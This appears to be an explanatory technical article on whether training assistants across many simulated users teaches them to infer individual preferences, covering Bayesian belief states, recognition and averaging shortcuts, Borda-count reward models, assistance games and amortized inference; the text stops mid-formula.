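# Does training across many simulated users teach an AI system to infer individual preferences?

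## What it means to infer one person's preferences

Preference inference means working out what a particular person wants from what they do and say, as a friend does when choosing a present. An AI system faces this task whenever it serves many people who want different things, as film recommenders, chat assistants and household robots do. Few people will fill in a complete questionnaire about their tastes, and the developers of a new assistant have no records of people who haven't used it yet. Some developers therefore write programs that simulate users, give each one its own preferences, hide those preferences from the assistant, and train the assistant across thousands of encounters. They hope it learns the general skill of finding out what a new person wants.

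In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play 1,000 personas, drawn from a pool that matches census data. They simulated a week of each persona's daily activities with an assistant that offers help unprompted. The personas differ in when they welcome an interruption, which tasks matter to them, how much control they want to keep, what tone they like and how these preferences change from place to place. The assistant first learns from the whole population, then uses an individual user's feedback to adjust to that user.

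Training across many simulated users can also produce an assistant that only appears to infer individual preferences. It might learn behaviour that suits the simulated population as a whole and treat every new user the same way. Or it might match each new user to the simulated user they most resemble and treat them as that user. Both shortcuts are hard to detect because they give many people good answers.

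### A hidden preference and a visible history

Each simulated user has preference parameters, θ (theta), which are the numbers or description that determine what that user wants. The assistant sees only the history, meaning the user's choices, messages and corrections so far, and never θ itself. In each round of training, the developers draw a user from the training population, let the assistant interact with them, and score the result using that user's θ. They then clear the assistant's memory of the user and draw another. Because θ varies between users, an assistant that uses the history can score higher than one that ignores it.

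When the training signal is a reward, this is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to do one task well. Meta-RL trains a single agent on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from experience within the episode. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot chef. Kitchens differ in their layout and in where the pots are kept, so a robot that has practised in only one must relearn a good deal in the next. Practising in many kitchens can teach it how to find its way around a new one. An assistant is like the chef, with people in place of kitchens and their preferences in place of cupboards. The survey also notes that an agent that adapts quickly to tasks like those in its training may generalize less well to tasks unlike them.

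Probability theory provides a standard for the best an assistant could do. Before any history exists, the reasonable beliefs about θ are the frequencies of different preferences in the population, called the prior. Each observation then raises the weight of the values of θ that made it likely and lowers the weight of the others, giving the posterior. A strategy is Bayes-optimal if it achieves the best expected result given a stated prior and the evidence so far. The prior must be stated because the same behaviour can be optimal under one prior and poor under another.

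An assistant can act well without storing the whole history if it keeps a belief state, a summary of all the information the history contains about the hidden parameters. *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) identifies the important part of this summary as the posterior over tasks. An agent that has the posterior and can see its present situation gains nothing from rereading the past. The summary can be very small. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, for which the counts of heads and tails suffice because the order of the flips doesn't matter. When Ortega, Wang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) to predict flips of such coins, its memory states formed nearly the same lattice of counts that the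 theory predicts.

That network had learned to do the updating through its weights, without explicitly applying Bayes' rule, which statisticians call amortized inference. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) explains the term by its meaning in accounting, the gradual writing-off of an initial cost. Training a network on many simulated cases takes a lot of computation, but afterwards the network can produce an approximate posterior for a new case in one pass. The paper gives the example of a NASA satellite that takes about a million light measurements a day, each of which requires a separate inference. An assistant with millions of users has a similar problem, because it has to infer each user's preferences.

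For *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) created 1,000 simulated agents, each with fixed probabilities of moving up, down, left or right or of staying put. A network watched up to ten past moves by one agent and predicted its next move. The predictions were close to Bayes-optimal. Rabinowitz and colleagues treat the trained weights, which encode what agents in general are like, as the prior, and the network's summary of one agent as the posterior. They also tested the network on agents that were far more or far less erratic than those in training. It predicted these less well because its prior described the training population.

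### Three strategies an assistant could learn

A *population-average strategy* is behaviour tuned to the training population that does not change with the individual's history. It can arise unintentionally. Developers commonly train chat assistants on comparisons in which people mark which of two responses they prefer, and they pool these comparisons without recording who made them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that this pooling leads the model to rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives across all voters. They imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The majority benefits slightly, but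 the students who needed the grant are much worse off.

A *recognition strategy* matches a user to one or more users or types seen in training and acts on the match. It responds quickly to the individual, but only by choosing among the users and types fixed in training. *Individual inference* updates on a user's history and stays accurate even for preferences absent from training.

Guessing from group membership is a coarse form of recognition, in which the system matches a user to a type, such as "teenager" or "speaker of this dialect", rather than to an individual training user. Language models do this without being asked. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five open models conversations that differed only in small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or of playground games, and then asked for film recommendations. The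 users never stated their race, sex or age. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child shifted the recommendations of all five models, while cues suggesting a White user shifted none of them.

Group membership is a reasonable starting point for inferring a person's preferences. If older users of a travel service take the train more often, then a user's age is evidence, and a Bayesian would include it in the prior. It becomes a problem when the person's own words and choices cannot change the assistant's estimate. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, had simulated users state their gender, age, race or social class and then talk about food or hobbies stereotypical of another group. For some groups, the model followed the stereotype over the stated identity. For example, it could internally represent a user as female after he said he was a man and then asked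 about clothing design. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different signals of the same group change model behaviour in different ways, with dialect differing most from the others. If models were responding to real features of the group, the effects would probably be more consistent.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how individual people would rate texts for qualities such as politeness or offensiveness, using ratings from some 2,600 people. Adding each rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for raters who appeared in the training data, but made almost no difference for new raters. Most of the improvement came from raters with a unique combination of attributes, because the model had learned to use a description such as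 "a woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree" to identify a particular person.

### Train or plane

A small example makes the three strategies easy to compare. An assistant fills in travel bookings, and on each trip the user goes by train or by plane. Each user has a train rate p, the chance that they choose the train on any given trip, so here θ is just p. Rates vary across the population according to a Beta(3,2) distribution. A Beta distribution is a curve over the numbers between 0 and 1, and its two parameters act like counts of imaginary past observations (statisticians call them pseudo-counts), here three trips by train and two by plane. Its mean is 3/(3+2) = 0.6, but rates vary widely, and about one user in twelve has a train rate below 30%.

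Updating is simple addition. Each real train trip adds one to the first parameter and each flight adds one to the second.

Suppose a new user takes the train on one of five trips and the plane on the other four. The population-average strategy still predicts a 0.6 probability of taking the train on the next trip, so it fills in "train". Individual inference updates the Beta(3,2) prior to Beta(3+1, 2+4) = Beta(4,6), whose mean is 0.4, so it fills in "plane".

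For the recognition strategy, suppose that training included only two users, one with p = 0.9 and one with p = 0.3, equally often, so the average is also 0.6. The recogniser compares how probable the new user's history would be for each of them. A given sequence of one train trip and four flights has probability 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00009 for the frequent train traveller and 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 0.072 for the other. The odds are about 800 to 1, so the recogniser predicts almost exactly 0.30. That prediction looks reasonable for this user, and arguably better than the one from inference. It is better if the user's true rate is 0.3, because recognition reaches the right answer after a handful of trips, while inference takes dozens to get close.

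The next user has p = 0.6 and has taken the train on 60 of 100 trips. Inference gives Beta(63,42), with mean 0.6, while the recogniser predicts 0.30. The table shows the predicted chance that the next trip is by train for several histories.

| Trips by train so far | Population average | Individual inference | Recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trips yet | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
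| 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 20 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

For the user with p = 0.6, the recogniser starts with the right answer by luck and becomes less accurate as it collects evidence. The average strategy is also right about this user by luck, so a test on typical users alone could not distinguish averaging from inference.

Overall scores are also not much help in distinguishing an assistant that infers each user's preferences from one that follows the average. An assistant that fills in "train" for everyone is right on 60% of trips, while one that knew every user's p exactly would be right on about 69%. The nine-point loss falls entirely on the 31% of users who mostly fly. For them, the average strategy is right on 36% of trips, and full knowledge would raise that to 64%. The Pell Grant example has the same problem.

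### More data, more confidence, same error

The recogniser applies Bayes' rule correctly. Its mistake comes from its prior, which puts probability one half on 0.9, one half on 0.3 and zero on everything else. Updating multiplies prior weights by likelihoods, so any value with zero prior weight keeps zero weight, and no history can lead the recogniser to 0.6.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, showed that when a prior excludes the truth, the posterior gathers around the permitted candidates nearest to the truth. The recogniser has a finite list of candidates, and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the theorem for that case. "Nearest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a candidate predicts the data, per observation, than the truth would.

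The user's rate of 0.6 is halfway between 0.3 and 0.9, but by Kullback–Leibler divergence it is closer to 0.3 (0.19 against 0.31, using natural logarithms), because someone with a rate of 0.9 hardly ever flies and this user has flown forty times. The difference of about 0.12 per trip adds up to 11.9 over 100 trips, which gives odds of e^11.9, or about 150,000 to 1, in favour of 0.3. Another hundred trips at the same rate would square those odds but leave the prediction at about 0.3.

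In the long run, the recogniser predicts 0.3 for a newcomer whose true rate is below about 0.64 and 0.9 for one whose rate is above it. Two newcomers with rates of 0.62 and 0.66 therefore get very different predictions, even though they behave almost identically.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in general terms in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They describe two Bayesian predictors. The "memorizing predictor" has a prior limited to the tasks seen in training, and the "generalizing predictor" has a continuous prior over the whole distribution those tasks came from. One of their test problems, guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn from a few draws, is the train-or-plane example with more than two options. They find that trained transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) can behave like either predictor. Training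 over many users does reward Bayesian behaviour, under conditions that theory can make exact, but knowing that an assistant "acts like a Bayesian" settles little without knowing which prior it has.

The recogniser would do well with 1,000 training users instead of two. If their rates were drawn from Beta(3,2), about 170 would lie within 0.05 of the newcomer's 0.6, and a blend of those is hard to distinguish from real inference. This works because p is a single number, whereas real preferences have many parts. The personas of Xuan and colleagues vary in five categories, and if each category had just four settings, there would be 1,024 combinations, more than 1,000 personas can cover. The recogniser would match a user with an uncovered combination to the closest persona and assume that the user shared all of that persona's preferences. For example, it might send midnight reminders to someone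 who likes brief replies, because the training persona who liked brief replies also kept late hours.

### Doesn't all inference use averages?

One could object that averaging and inferring individual preferences are not distinct strategies, because correct inference also relies on the average when evidence is scarce. With no history, individual inference predicts 60% for everyone, just as the average strategy does. After five trips, it still pulls the estimate toward the average, predicting 40% for a user who has taken the train 20% of the time. Averaging and inferring may therefore be two ends of one scale, in which case it makes little sense to ask which of them an assistant has learned.

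The premise is correct, and the example shows exactly how far it goes. After n trips, the prediction of individual inference is

(5/(5+n)) × 0.6 + (n/(5+n)) × (the user's own train rate so far).

The 5 is the number of imaginary trips in the prior. After five real trips, the population and the person have equal weight, so the estimate is 0.4, halfway between 0.6 and 0.2. Relying on the population at that stage is good practice because five trips are weak evidence. An assistant that ignored the population would conclude from a single flight that the user never takes trains.

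The conclusion doesn't follow, though, because the weight on the population shrinks as the user's history grows. It is a half after five trips, a fifth after twenty and less than a twentieth after a hundred. Under the average strategy it stays at one. The confusion can arise because the Bayesian formula is itself a weighted average over hypotheses, but Ortega and colleagues stress that it gives an adaptive strategy, "not a static average predictor", because each observation changes the weights. A series of predictions for the same user, made as the history grows, therefore distinguishes inference from averaging, which a single prediction may not do.

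Inference and recognition both change their estimates as a user's history grows, and recognition does so faster. They differ in where the estimate ends up for a user unlike any in training. For the traveller who takes the train on 20 of 100 trips, inference has reached 0.22 and is still approaching the user's own rate of 0.20, while the recogniser remains at 0.30. The recogniser would look excellent if tested on a user from its training data. A test for individual inference therefore needs a growing history and a held-out user, one who contributed no training data, whose preferences differ from those of the training users.

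The Beta(3,2) prior gives some weight to every rate between 0 and 1, so an assistant that starts from it can learn the rate of any traveller who has a fixed one. It cannot represent someone who takes the train whenever snow is forecast and flies otherwise. For that person, the assistant would settle with growing confidence on an overall rate of perhaps 0.2 and keep booking flights when snow is forecast. This is the recogniser's failure at a higher level. Beck and colleagues describe the same hazard in meta-RL, where the tasks at test time may fall outside anything the training distribution could have produced. A claim that an assistant infers individual preferences therefore applies only to some range of preferences, and that range has to extend beyond the users it trained on.

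## Theory: when training over many users rewards inference

Ortega and colleagues derive the basic result for an assistant that only predicts each user's next choice. If the assistant has a memory and never sees θ, Bayes' rule gives the predictions with the lowest average loss over the training population. How strongly training rewards attention to the individual depends on how the users differ and on what the developers score.

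### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

In each round of training, a user with parameters θ turns up with probability P(θ) and produces a sequence of choices τ with probability P(τ | θ). Before each choice, the network gives every option a probability π, based on the choices so far. It then pays the log loss, which is −log π for the option the user took. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The losses along a sequence add up to −log π(τ), so the average loss over training is

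Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) × [−log π(τ)].

The network cannot see θ, so π(τ) is the same whichever user produced the sequence. The terms in θ therefore collect into P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ), the frequency of τ in the whole of training, which leaves

−Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ).

This is the cross-entropy between P and π. It equals the entropy of P, which is unpredictability that no network can remove, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to π. The divergence is zero when π equals P and positive otherwise, so the best network reproduces P. After a history h, its prediction is

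P(next choice | h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) × P(next choice | θ, h).

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the predictions for every possible user, weighted by the posterior.

The travellers whose train rates follow Beta(3,2) show the same point without algebra. Among all training users who took the train on one of their first five trips, 40% take it on the sixth. A network that sees such a history does best, on average, by predicting 0.4, which is also the Bayesian answer. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered" because its frequencies already follow Bayes' rule, so the network only has to fit them.

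P(θ) in these formulas is the distribution the developers actually drew users from. If they reuse a fixed list of 1,000 simulated users, the sums run over that list, and the optimum is the recogniser rather than a system that infers individual preferences.

### How much a history is worth

Under log loss, ignoring the history raises a predictor's average loss by the mutual information between the history and the next choice, which is how much the history reduces uncertainty about that choice on average. In the travel example, the history helps only by revealing the user's train rate, so it can never reduce the loss more than knowing that rate would.

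Suppose half the users take the train on 90% of trips and the other half on 30%. A predictor that always assigns the train a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.97 bits per trip. A predictor given each user's type would lose 0.47 bits on the first type and 0.88 on the second, an average of 0.68. Knowing the type therefore reduces the loss by about 0.30 bits per trip. Seeing one of a user's past trips reduces it by 0.10 bits, and seeing five reduces it by 0.24, most of the possible reduction.

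This advantage grows with the number of trips. Ortega and colleagues show that, over a history of any length, the Bayesian predictor loses at most log₂(1/P(θ)) bits more than one that knew θ from the start. With two equally common types, the extra loss from having to learn the user's type is therefore at most 1 bit. The population-average strategy ignores the history, so it keeps losing extra bits on every trip, about 30 over 100 trips.

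Other populations give much weaker incentives, and the incentive can also depend on how success is scored. The table compares a predictor scored by log loss with a recommender that earns a point whenever its suggestion matches the user's choice.

| Train rates of the two types | Saving per trip from knowing the type (log loss) | Matches if it always suggests the train | Matches if it knows the type |
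|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.30 bits | 60% | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.09 bits | 75% | 75% |
| 0.62 and 0.58 | 0.001 bits | 60% | 60% |

With rates of 0.62 and 0.58, a predictor that doesn't use the history comes within about 0.1% of the best possible loss. Training on noisy samples could easily miss a difference that small.

The pair 0.9 and 0.6 is more troubling because these users do differ, with one flying on 10% of trips and the other on 40%. The train is still the best suggestion for both, whatever their histories show, so a recommender trained to match their choices gains nothing by telling them apart. People often agree on a first choice but differ in how much they like the second. A developer who wants the assistant to learn such differences has to score something that depends on them, such as the probabilities it states or the backup it chooses when the trains are full.

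### The value of asking

For assistants that act, Ortega and colleagues replace the log loss with the total reward over an episode. After each history h, the Bayes-optimal assistant takes the action with the highest value

Q(h, a) = expected reward now + expected reward later, if the assistant goes on to act as well as possible.

Both expectations use the posterior over θ. The second includes what the assistant will learn from the user's reaction, so an action can be worth taking for the information it produces even if it brings no immediate reward.

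Suppose the assistant has to book several trips at once for a user who chooses the train with probability 0.9 or 0.3, each equally likely. It scores a point for each booking the user would have chosen, and it can first ask a question that reveals the probability but annoys the user, which loses it half a point. Without asking, it books the train every time and expects 0.6 points per trip. After asking, it expects 0.8. The gain is 0.2 points per trip, so asking makes up for the penalty only if there are at least three trips. An assistant trained only on the reward from the next booking would never ask. If the bookings come one at a time, the question helps less, because seeing the user's first choice raises the expected score on the second trip from 0.6 to 0.7 without it.

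Training gives a different result when the network imitates an expert who knows θ, a case that Ortega and colleagues also analyse. The optimal imitator takes each action with the probability that the expert would take it, averaged over the posterior, which is called Thompson sampling. An expert who already knows what the user wants has no reason to ask, so the imitator doesn't learn to ask either. Demonstrations from such experts can therefore teach an assistant to infer preferences from what it observes without teaching it to seek more information.

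### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described helping someone with unknown preferences as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. Its definition has these parts:

- a set of world states s, and a rule for how the two players' actions change them
- a set of actions for the human, a_H, and one for the robot, a_R
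- a set Θ of possible preference parameters
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive
- a distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ, and a discount on later rewards.

Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. The shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn what the human wants and the human a reason to teach it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Suppose the person makes two staples whenever θ is below one third. A robot that sees two staples should then act as though θ were one sixth, the mean of its posterior, and make 90 staples.

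A person with θ = 0.49 likes staples slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 to them and one of each is worth 1.00, so if they were working alone they would make two staples. But a robot that expects people to act as if they were working alone would conclude only that θ is below a half. It would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when fifty of each would have been worth 50. The person does better by giving up 0.02 and making one of each, which shows the robot that they have almost no preference. In the best joint strategy, everyone with θ between about 0.45 and 0.55 makes one of each.

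Computing the best strategy for both players at once is hard, but training with simulated users is simpler because a program fixes the human's behaviour in advance. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, use a result of Shah and colleagues from 2020: against a fixed human policy, an assistance game is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a decision problem for one agent that sees only part of the state. The reduction treats the user as part of the environment and θ as the part of the state that the assistant can't see. When the user takes action a_H in state s, the assistant's belief b changes according to

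new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ),

where π_H is the probability that a user with parameters θ acts that way. The assistant then picks the action with the best expected total reward under the new belief. This is the same problem that meta-RL over simulated users sets, so the Bayes-optimal assistant is the solution of the POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a related result for the case where both players can choose their strategies. There too, the robot needs to remember only its belief about θ and the current state.

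The update depends on π_H, so the assistant learns how the simulated users act along with what they prefer. If a person acting alone makes one paperclip and one staple, θ is exactly 0.5, but if the person is teaching the assistant, the same choice means θ could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) adds that the human's best action generally depends on what the assistant currently believes, as when people explain more to someone who has misunderstood them. The simulated humans in Laidlaw and colleagues' work act on the state and θ alone, so an assistant trained with them gets no practice with people who adjust to its beliefs.

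In other recent theory, both the human and the assistant learn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated games in which the human's private state can change from round to round. It measures success by "assistance regret", which is how far the result falls short of a fixed fraction of what the best joint policy would have achieved in hindsight.

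### When the query gives away the answer

A user's history has no value if the assistant can work out the right answer from the current request alone. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker et al., 2019) describes a system that suggests prescriptions from a patient's symptoms and a record of how that patient responded to earlier drugs. If the symptoms are distinctive enough to identify each training patient, the network can store the right drug for each one in its weights and ignore the record. It would score very well in training, but for a new patient it would be no better than a system trained on pooled data without records.

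Yin and colleagues define complete memorization as zero mutual information between the network's answer and the history, once the query and the trained weights are fixed. Memorization is harmful when the history would have helped.

They produced the effect in several experiments. In one, a network had to work out the angle of an object in an image from a few labelled examples of that object. There were only 50 training objects, so a network could memorize each one's standard position. Networks that did this failed on new objects, even though their training error was lower than that of networks that used the examples. In another experiment, networks had to sort handwritten characters into 20 classes after seeing one example of each, and every character kept the same class number throughout training. MAML, a standard method that adapts a network to each task with a few steps of further training,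 got 7.8% right on new characters, compared with 5% for guessing.

One remedy is to shuffle the class numbers for every task, so that the network can't memorize them and has to use the examples. Yin and colleagues instead penalize the amount of information in the weights that do not adapt to the task, which raised accuracy on the characters from 7.8% to 83.3%.

Training on simulated users risks the same problem. A persona written by a language model usually has a job, some favourite topics and a manner of speaking, and much of this may show in the first message. If each persona is recognisable from its opening line, an assistant can memorise 1,000 sets of preferences and ignore everything the user says afterwards. Developers can prevent this by giving the same opening line to users who want different things. But assigning preferences to personas completely at random would erase real patterns,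 such as older customers taking the train more often. Yin and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where nobody could assign prescriptions to symptoms at random because the two are related for good reasons. A better design would keep the real patterns but give every visible profile a range of preferences.

### Which average a merged reward model learns

The history also becomes useless if the reward stops depending on θ. This happens when developers replace each user's own score with a single reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. The usual version follows the Bradley–Terry model, which gives response y a score r(y) and predicts that someone prefers y to z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The reward model doesn't take the identity of the person choosing as an input, so an assistant trained on these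 scores gets the same reward for a response whoever the user is, and gains nothing by working out what this user wants.

These are the scores that, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, rank responses by Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. When training has reached its minimum, the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over opponents, equals the actual one, which is the Borda count:

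Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

This differs from the average of what users want. Suppose an assistant can suggest a night train, a morning train or a coach. Six users in ten value these at 10, 2 and 0, and the other four value them at 1, 3 and 2. Given two options, each user picks the one they value more.

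| Option | Average value to users | Wins against the other two, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Night train | 6.4 | 60% |
| Morning train | 2.4 | 70% |
| Coach | 0.8 | 20% |

The night train has by far the highest average value, and most users prefer it to either alternative. The reward model still ranks the morning train first, because everyone prefers it to the coach. Without the coach on the list, the night train would come first. With no information about the user, an ideal assistant would suggest the night train, so the merged reward model's top choice is wrong even as a default.

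Borda count goes wrong here because it ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it averages each option's percentile rank in each user's list, so the jump from 2 to 10 counts no more than the jump from 2 to 3. Average rank and average utility agree in some cases, such as when individual tastes vary around the mean in the same random way for every option. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that Borda count may partly explain why some chat models feel like "the safe average", since it favours options that few people rank last.

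More anonymous comparisons don't help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry estimate converges to the Borda ranking even with unlimited comparisons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average utility from anonymous comparisons. If 60% of comparisons favour the train over the plane, 60% of people may always prefer the train, or everyone may pick it 60% of the time. The pooled data look identical in both cases, but in the first, one choice reveals all of a user's future choices, while in the second, a user's history doesn't help predict their next choice.

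Two choices from the same person would distinguish these cases, because the choices would always agree in the first population and agree 52% of the time in the second. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many comparisons per user are needed in general, starting from an earlier proof that one is not enough to recover average utility. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses. Such a ranking links several comparisons to one person, and pooling removes that link. The paper on response times also uses how long each person took to choose.

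The merging affects only users whom the reward model cannot distinguish. If the prompt includes a user's history and that same user judges the responses, the model can learn that people with different histories prefer different things. It cannot learn this if annotators judge responses to other people's conversations, because the history then belongs to someone other than the judge. Simulated users avoid this problem if each one scores the assistant with its own θ.

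### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes the best possible network, which training may not find. Ortega and colleagues assume that the network can represent the Bayesian predictor and that training reaches the minimum of the loss, and they call this "a very strong assumption". The assumption can fail badly for assistants that take actions. Laidlaw and colleagues found that an assistant trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing in a building game where a much more helpful strategy existed.

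Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a trained network's squared prediction error into two parts. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains after the history, which even a perfect Bayesian predictor has. The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained network and that predictor. They bound this gap for a simplified transformer that gives every past observation equal weight. One term in the bound shrinks as the total number of observations in training grows, but another shrinks only with the number of training sequences. If each sequence comes from a new user, longer histories cannot fully make up for having too few users.

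The theorem gives no guarantee outside the training population. The loss averages only over histories that occur in training, so it doesn't constrain how a network responds to any other history. Ortega and colleagues point out that this includes histories longer than those in training. An assistant trained on ten-message conversations may therefore stop updating properly at the fiftieth message, even for a familiar type of user. Wakayama and Suzuki bound the Bayes gap when the questions differ from those in training but the link between questions and answers follows the same distribution. Their bound grows in proportion to the size of the difference. This would apply to a familiar population of users with unfamiliar requests, but not to people with new kinds of preferences.

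The theorem also constrains only the network's outputs. Many different internal computations give the same predictions on the training data, and Ortega and colleagues note that networks trained from different random starting points can end up with different memory states. Different beliefs about a user can also give the same prediction. Suppose a user likes a hotel that is cheap and central. They may care moderately about both price and location, or entirely about one of them. For a cheap hotel far from the centre, both beliefs can predict the same lukewarm average rating, although under the second the user will either love it or hate it. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives a mathematical example of this kind. The difference matters when an assistant is deciding whether to ask a question, because the answer would be much more useful in the second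 case.

Aswadi and colleagues recover a network's implied belief from the way it continues a history. They tried this on a transformer trained on sequences of ones and zeros in which every rate of ones was equally likely. They had it generate many long continuations of the same history, then calculated the rate of ones in each completed sequence. The distribution of those rates is the network's posterior. After a history of 5 ones and 27 zeros, it closely matched the correct posterior, Beta(6,28). With no history, the procedure recovered the prior.

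## Amortized inference: networks trained to output a posterior

Aswadi and colleagues had to reconstruct a network's belief from its predictions because the network never output the belief. Developers who simulate users choose each user's θ, so they can get the belief more directly by training a network to take a history and output a probability distribution over θ. Scientists already use this method to fit simulations of cells, epidemics and human reaction times, and have learned a good deal about how it fails.

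### The algorithm

Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow 2*, describe the standard procedure, which their software library carries out. Applied to users, it has four steps:

1. Draw a user's θ from the prior.
2. Simulate that user's history h.
3. Feed h to the network, which outputs a distribution q(θ | h).
4. Compute the loss −log q(θ | h) at the true θ, adjust the weights to reduce it, and start again with a new user.

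The developers never have to calculate the true posterior. They need only a program that produces histories, not a formula for how probable a history is.

To see why this works, take a single history h. Many simulated users with different values of θ will produce it, and by definition their values follow the true posterior p(θ | h). The network's average loss on this history is therefore

Σ_θ p(θ | h) × [−log q(θ | h)] = entropy of p(θ | h) + KL(p(θ | h) ‖ q(θ | h)),

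where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As with a network that predicts the next choice, only the divergence depends on the network, so the lowest possible loss belongs to a network that outputs the true posterior for every history the simulator can produce.

For example, train rates among simulated travellers who took the train on one of five trips follow Beta(4,6). If a network ignored the trips and output the prior, Beta(3,2), its average loss on these travellers would be about 0.8 bits higher than if it output Beta(4,6). Training pushes the network to close that gap.

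Prior-data fitted networks are trained in almost the same way. A transformer trains on many small datasets drawn from a prior and predicts the missing labels in each. It thus learns to output the posterior predictive distribution rather than a posterior over θ.

### Errors from the network and errors from the simulator

A network may be unable to represent the true posterior. Suppose every traveller has a train rate of either 0.9 or 0.3, and the network can only output a bell curve. If the two rates are equally likely given a traveller's history, the best bell curve is centred on 0.6, a rate that no traveller has. Too little training also causes errors. Larger networks, more flexible outputs and more simulations reduce these errors, and developers can measure the remaining ones because they know every simulated user's θ.

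More simulations won't fix errors caused by a wrong simulator. Ideally, the training loss would average over real people's histories, but nobody knows real people's θ, so developers use simulated histories instead. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, point out that this substitution assumes the simulator matches reality. If it doesn't, even perfect training only makes the network right about simulated people. A wrong prior can also cause problems, even when each simulated user behaves realistically, because the network gets little practice with people who are common in reality but rare in the simulation.

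### Agents with a belief module

An assistant also has to act on its posterior. Humplik and colleagues divided their agents into a belief module, which maps the history to a distribution over tasks, and a policy, which chooses an action based on that distribution and the current situation. The belief module is trained to predict the true description of the hidden task. The policy never receives this description, and the module doesn't need it after training. Because the task and the history are drawn together, the true task is an exact sample from the posterior, and log loss works as it does above.

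Humplik and colleagues also showed that the posterior for a given history doesn't depend on the policy that produced that history. The belief module can therefore keep learning from episodes recorded by earlier, less competent versions of the agent. Developers could reuse old conversations with simulated users in the same way, as long as the users' replies depended only on θ and the conversation.

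Humplik and colleagues compared several prediction targets in a task where a robot ball had to roll over the tiles of a three-by-three pad in a hidden order. Predicting the order itself worked better than predicting the task's index number in the training set. Training on index numbers seems to teach the module to recognize tasks, because it can only assign probability to tasks it has already met. Orders have parts that recur in new combinations. Once the agent had found two tiles, the module trained on orders predicted that the third would be a neighbouring tile, since the hidden orders always moved between neighbours. But agents trained on about 600 of the 704 possible orders did not fully generalize to the rest. For simulated users, this suggests training the module to predict the preferences themselves rather than which persona the user is.

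Sometimes no usable description of the task exists. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, train a belief without one. An encoder reads the history up to time t and outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve over a short list of numbers, m. A decoder then uses m to predict the rewards and events of the whole episode, including those still to come. At each step, training maximizes

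E[log p(whole episode | m)] − KL(q(m | history to t) ‖ q(m | history to t−1)),

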